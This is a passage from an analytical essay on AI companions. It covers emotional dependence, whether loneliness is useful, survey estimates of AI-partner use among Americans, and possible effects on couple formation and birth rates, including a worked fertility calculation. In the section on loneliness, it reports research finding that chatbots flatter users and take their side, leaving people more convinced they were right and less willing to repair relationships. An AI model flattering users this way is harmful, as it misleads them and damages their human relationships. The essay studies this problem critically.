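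Some of the looseness comes from the questionnaires, which researchers often adapt from scales for social media or smartphone addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some measures may mix emotional and practical dependence. An office worker who panics when ChatGPT is down before a deadline could score like someone who misses an AI boyfriend. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, describes users who feel "incomplete" without access to AI, which would fit either person. Frequency of use is no better a guide. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can use a chatbot equally often when one is enjoying a casual chat and the other relies on it to control her emotions.

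Some evidence suggests that users feel distress at separation. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users complained that their companion had become a different person. De Freitas and colleagues found signs of mourning and worse mental health in users' posts about the change. In their surveys, active users said they felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. Active users are a select group, but for some of them the bond seems to meet at least one of the criteria.

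### Is loneliness useful?

Relieving loneliness could itself be a problem if loneliness is useful. Paul Bloom made this case in a New Yorker essay, "A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem", published in July 2025, a few weeks after Fleischman hosted him on her podcast. He drew on the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, who compared loneliness to hunger. Both are unpleasant because they push people to get something they need. Loneliness can make a person call an old friend, apologize or become better company, and Bloom fears that someone with an endlessly agreeable AI companion will have less reason to do these things.

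Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes a similar point in an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), *When lonely hearts turn to AI*. A good friend will sometimes tell you to get out of bed, or that you were wrong and should apologize, while chatbots tend to take the user's side. They imitate empathy well, she says, but don't share anyone's pain or joy.

In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how such agreement affects people. Across two experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who got flattering advice from a chatbot about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering chatbot more highly and were more willing to use it again. This is some of the best evidence that chatbots could harm human bonds, even if people spend as much time with friends as before.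 It also lends some support to the concern about empathy in the 2020 coverage of Fleischman, although the experiments tested advice from chatbots, not dolls.

Cacioppo's own research points to a weakness in the comparison with hunger. People who have been lonely for a long time often become wary of others and expect rejection, so their loneliness can drive them further from company. An AI companion that made them feel calmer, or let them practice a difficult conversation, might make it easier for them to approach someone. The Replika users who said the app had stimulated their relationships could be examples.

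Bloom accepts that loneliness is useless as a signal to people who cannot act on it. An elderly person with dementia whose friends have died and who has no visitors gains nothing from feeling lonely, and Bloom thinks it would be cruel to deny her the comfort of a machine. He worries more about young people, who still have time to make friends and need to learn how.

In the survey by Zhang and her colleagues, however, the link between confiding in a chatbot and low well-being was strongest among users with the least human support, the people who best fit Bloom's exception. But Character.AI's users tend to be young, and many of the isolated ones could still find friends. For an 85-year-old who can't leave her house, the alternative to a chatbot may be an evening of television. In De Freitas' experiments, talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and the same may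 be true of television.

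## How common could AI partners become, and would they lower birth rates?

Fleischman's clearest prediction about uptake is her 2018 argument about courtship and sex robots, from *Fleischman on Evolutionary Psychology and Sex Robots*. It holds only if courtship becomes more demanding. She later expected robots to "emulate" a surplus of women, which would also require a fair number of men to use them. In her known statements, she gives no figure or date for this, and she doesn't forecast how many people will have AI partners or what will happen to births.

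Many users of romantic AI also have a human partner, so a forecast that use will rise does not imply that most people will prefer machines.

### How many people have tried one?

The best-known figure comes from a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults by the Wheatley Institute, a center at Brigham Young University that works to strengthen the family and religion. The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* reports that 19 percent said they had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. The rate was 31 percent among men aged 18 to 30 and 23 percent among women of that age. Among older adults it was 15 percent for men and 10 percent for women.

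The overall figure of 19 percent is probably too high for the country as a whole. The researchers recruited 1,000 extra young adults to study them more closely, and the figure seems to include them all. Adults aged 18 to 30 make up a little over a fifth of the adult population. Weighting them at that share would lower the overall rate to about 16 percent.

The dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute surveyed 5,001 single Americans in 2025. Mashable reported that 16 percent of all the singles and 33 percent of the Gen Z singles, defined by Match (2025) as those aged 18 to 27, had engaged with AI as a romantic companion. The question was broad, though. According to a summary by the radio station Alice 96.5, *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating?*, it gave the example of companionship or emotional support that a person would normally get from a romantic partner. A student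 who talked to ChatGPT for a week after a breakup could truthfully say yes without having thought of it as a boyfriend.

Questions about recent use produce lower numbers. Gallup surveyed nearly 2,500 Americans aged 18 to 28 in a study completed in October 2025 (Fortune, 2026). One in ten had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month, according to *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026). Match Group surveyed about 1,000 singles aged 18 to 39 in spring 2026. Among those aged 18 to 24, 12 percent had tried a companion app in the past three months, according to its report *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits*. Most of these users gave boredom or role-play as a reason, and only 38 percent said they wanted a genuine connection.

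The lowest figure comes from the most careful sample, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Pew asked chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots "for companionship", and those who said yes made up 4 percent of all adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The share was 7 percent among people under 30 and 1 percent among those 65 and over, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

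At the high end, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72 percent of American teenagers had used them, but only about a third had done so for social interaction and relationships. That category includes friendship and practice conversations as well as romance.

These are the results for young people, from the loosest question to the strictest:

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
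|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Teenagers | Used an AI companion at least once | 72% |
| Match, 2025 | Singles aged 18–27 | Ever engaged with AI as a romantic companion | 33% |
| Wheatley Institute | Adults aged 18–30 | Ever chatted with a simulated romantic partner | 31% of men, 23% of women |
| Match Group, 2026 | Singles aged 18–24 | Tried a companion app in the past three months | 12% |
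| Gallup, 2025 | Adults aged 18–28 | Used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | 10% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Adults aged 18–29 | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 7% |

Wording can't explain all of the gap between Pew's figure and Gallup's. Companionship is a broader category than romance, so Pew's figure should be higher, but it is lower. Wording may still account for some of it. Some people who play with an AI boyfriend out of boredom may not call it companionship, and "Do you ever use" sounds like a question about a current habit, which would leave out people who tried it once and stopped.

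Survey results also depend on how pollsters find people. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, whereas the Wheatley Institute used an online sample filled to quotas for age, sex and race. People who join online panels to earn rewards sometimes click through without reading, and when a behavior is rare, even a few percent of careless answers can outnumber the real cases. In a 2022 experiment with such a panel, 12 percent of respondents under 30 told Pew they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

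*Secret Soulmates* surveyed 2,431 people aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Fifteen percent said they often chatted with an AI that acts like a committed romantic partner, and another 34 percent had at least experimented with it (the figure is 20 to 30 percent in the report's own summary). Together that is about half of young people in relationships, nearly double the rate the same lead researcher found among all young adults about a year earlier. Use may have grown quickly, but there are reasons for caution. Fifteen percent of the sample also described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, well above the share in national polls, so either the sample was unusual or some people weren't answering carefully. The survey also didn't define "often", though Willoughby and colleagues believe it means at least once a month.

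Around a quarter of Americans under 30 seem to have tried an AI partner, and perhaps a tenth use one in a given month. The monthly figure is less certain.

### Do users prefer machines?

None of these surveys asked people whether they regard a chatbot as their partner. The closest questions were about preference. In the Wheatley survey, 21 percent of the people who had chatted with a simulated partner said they preferred it to communicating with a real person. That is about 4 percent of everyone surveyed.

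*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a similar result. Its headline finding is that 27 percent of adults who use the internet are "AI companion users", but this includes anyone who had used a chatbot to amuse themselves in the past six months, which was the most common reason. Only 9 percent of the companion users, or about 2.4 percent of adults online, had used a chatbot for romantic chat. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59 percent of the companion users chose friends and family, 27 percent valued both about equally, and 11 percent, or about 3 percent of adults online, chose AI.

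Preferring a chatbot for conversation is also very different from giving up on a human partner. *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* (Dolan, 2025) reports that users of romantic chatbots in the Wheatley survey spent an average of about 50 minutes a week with them. That average could include a few people who spend every evening with a chatbot, but it seems much less than the time married couples typically spend together.

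*Counterfeit Connections* mentions an earlier poll in which one in four young adults thought AI girlfriends and boyfriends could replace real-life romance. But singles in the Match Group survey felt negative about dating an AI themselves, by roughly four to one. Match Group runs dating services, so it has an interest in that result, though its usage figures are in line with Gallup's.

The use of AI partners is still likely to rise. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from 33 percent who had ever used one in the summer of 2024. All of these people have access to software that can act as a romantic partner if they ask. But the surveys of AI partners used different questions and samples, so their results can't be combined to show a trend, and they give no evidence that most people will come to prefer machines.

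Wide use also doesn't guarantee a lasting business. About 3 percent of adults in the Pew survey used Character.AI, which would be roughly eight million people. The company, once worth over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service is supposed to keep running, so the company's failure doesn't necessarily mean its users will go back to dating.

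### Would fewer people form couples?

AI partners would lower birth rates only if regular use prevented or delayed people from forming lasting couples, and those people then had fewer children than they otherwise would have. The evidence is weaker for each successive step.

On couples, the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates* reports that young adults who regularly used a romantic AI were 46 percent less likely to be in a stable relationship and 40 percent less likely to communicate well with their partner. They were also more satisfied with their relationship. Willoughby and his co-authors call this satisfaction a false and temporary happiness that hides the damage, but they didn't test that explanation, and they could also have counted lower satisfaction as damage.

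*Secret Soulmates* acknowledges that unhappy couples may simply be more likely to turn to chatbots, since the survey took place at one point in time. Married people were the heaviest users, with 17 percent chatting often compared with 13 percent of those who were dating. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI partners mainly keep people single. Among users, 68 percent believed the chatbot enhanced their human relationships, although 54 percent also said it replaced particular ones.

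Experiments on related technology have had mixed results. In *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, Lim, Yong and Tan (2025) argue that AI-generated pictures of attractive people give users a false sense that desirable mates are plentiful, which makes them slower to commit. They cite research in which men who saw ten photographs of attractive women reported less commitment to their long-term partners. But they also cite a 2023 study by Gurit Birnbaum and colleagues, in which people in relationships desired their partners more after a flirtatious virtual encounter. Lim and colleagues conclude that the effect probably depends on circumstances that nobody has identified yet.

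AI partners might also reduce the number of couples through stigma. Two in five singles in the Match Group survey said they would refuse to date someone who used a companion app, as did 51 percent of women aged 18 to 24. A man who tried an app because he was lonely could find it harder to get a date if he told people about it. In *Secret Soulmates*, more than half of the regular users hadn't fully told their partners about their use.

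Researchers lack a study that follows single people for several years and compares how many AI companion users and similar non-users find a partner. Surveys of existing couples can't measure this because they leave out people who stayed single.

### Would fewer children be born?

*Digital Desire*, a review of 32 studies by Grace, Li and Ajao-Rotimi in the European Medical Journal, examines reproduction most directly. Most of the people in the studies were in their twenties and thirties. Some studies reported less motivation to find a human partner and changes in sexual behavior. According to the review, these "may plausibly" lead people to form couples later, reduce sex between partners and make conception less likely. The review also describes users who wanted children with their AI partner or said that the partner was pregnant, so some people who choose an AI partner evidently still want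 a family.

The review doesn't report an effect on the number of births. Its surveys and interviews ranged from 8 to 1,131 users, it covered only work in English, and it included preprints because the field is so new. Grace and colleagues call for long-term studies, especially of whole populations. Their conclusion that AI partners "can have direct implications for fertility rates" is therefore a hypothesis, and they assume that growing numbers of people are substituting AI for human partners.

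Birth rates were falling well before AI partners spread, so AI partners can't have caused the long decline, though they could still add to it. Demographers usually measure birth rates by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. In the United States it fell from about 2.12 in 2007 to about 1.66 in 2022, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. Replika launched in 2017 with a small audience, and both Character.AI and ChatGPT opened to the public late in 2022. The US rate fell further, to about 1.6 in 2024, but most babies born that year had parents who were together before Character.AI or ChatGPT existed. In South Korea, where the fall has been much steeper, the rate rose slightly in 2024 while chatbots were spreading.

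### A worked example

Here is a hypothetical calculation of how much they might add. Suppose 100 women go through life at today's American birth rates, and 80 of them become mothers, with two children each on average. They would have 160 children, a total fertility rate of 1.6. Now suppose AI partners lead some of the 80 to have no children, and nothing else changes.

| Would-be mothers who have no children | Mothers per 100 women | Total fertility rate |
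|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1.60 |
| 1% | 79.2 | 1.58 |
| 5% | 76 | 1.52 |
| 10% | 72 | 1.44 |
| 20% | 64 | 1.28 |

The rate falls by the same percentage as the number of mothers if the women who remain childless would have had average-sized families. The Wheatley survey suggests roughly which row applies. If 23 percent of young women have tried an AI partner and a fifth of those prefer it to talking to people, then about 5 percent of young women have that preference. Even on the extreme assumption that none of them had children, the rate would fall by 0.08. The fall between 2007 and 2022 was almost six times as large. For AI partners to cause another fall of the same proportion, about 22 percent of would-be mothers would have to remain childless because of them.

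The example counts women because the total fertility rate does. A man who leaves dating for a chatbot lowers births only if a woman who would have had children with him doesn't have them with somebody else, and that depends on who else leaves dating. People who take up AI partners may also have been less likely than average to have children, in which case counting users would exaggerate the effect.

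AI partners could lower birth rates more by delaying births than by leaving people childless, at least for a while. The demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney showed in 1998 that the total fertility rate drops when women postpone births, even if they eventually have just as many children. If the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year every year, the rate is about 10 percent lower than it would otherwise be, so 1.6 would become 1.44. It recovers when the postponement stops. If a generation spent a few years with chatbots before settling down, the annual rate could therefore fall alarmingly even if their families ended up the usual size, provided that the women didn't wait until they could no longer conceive.
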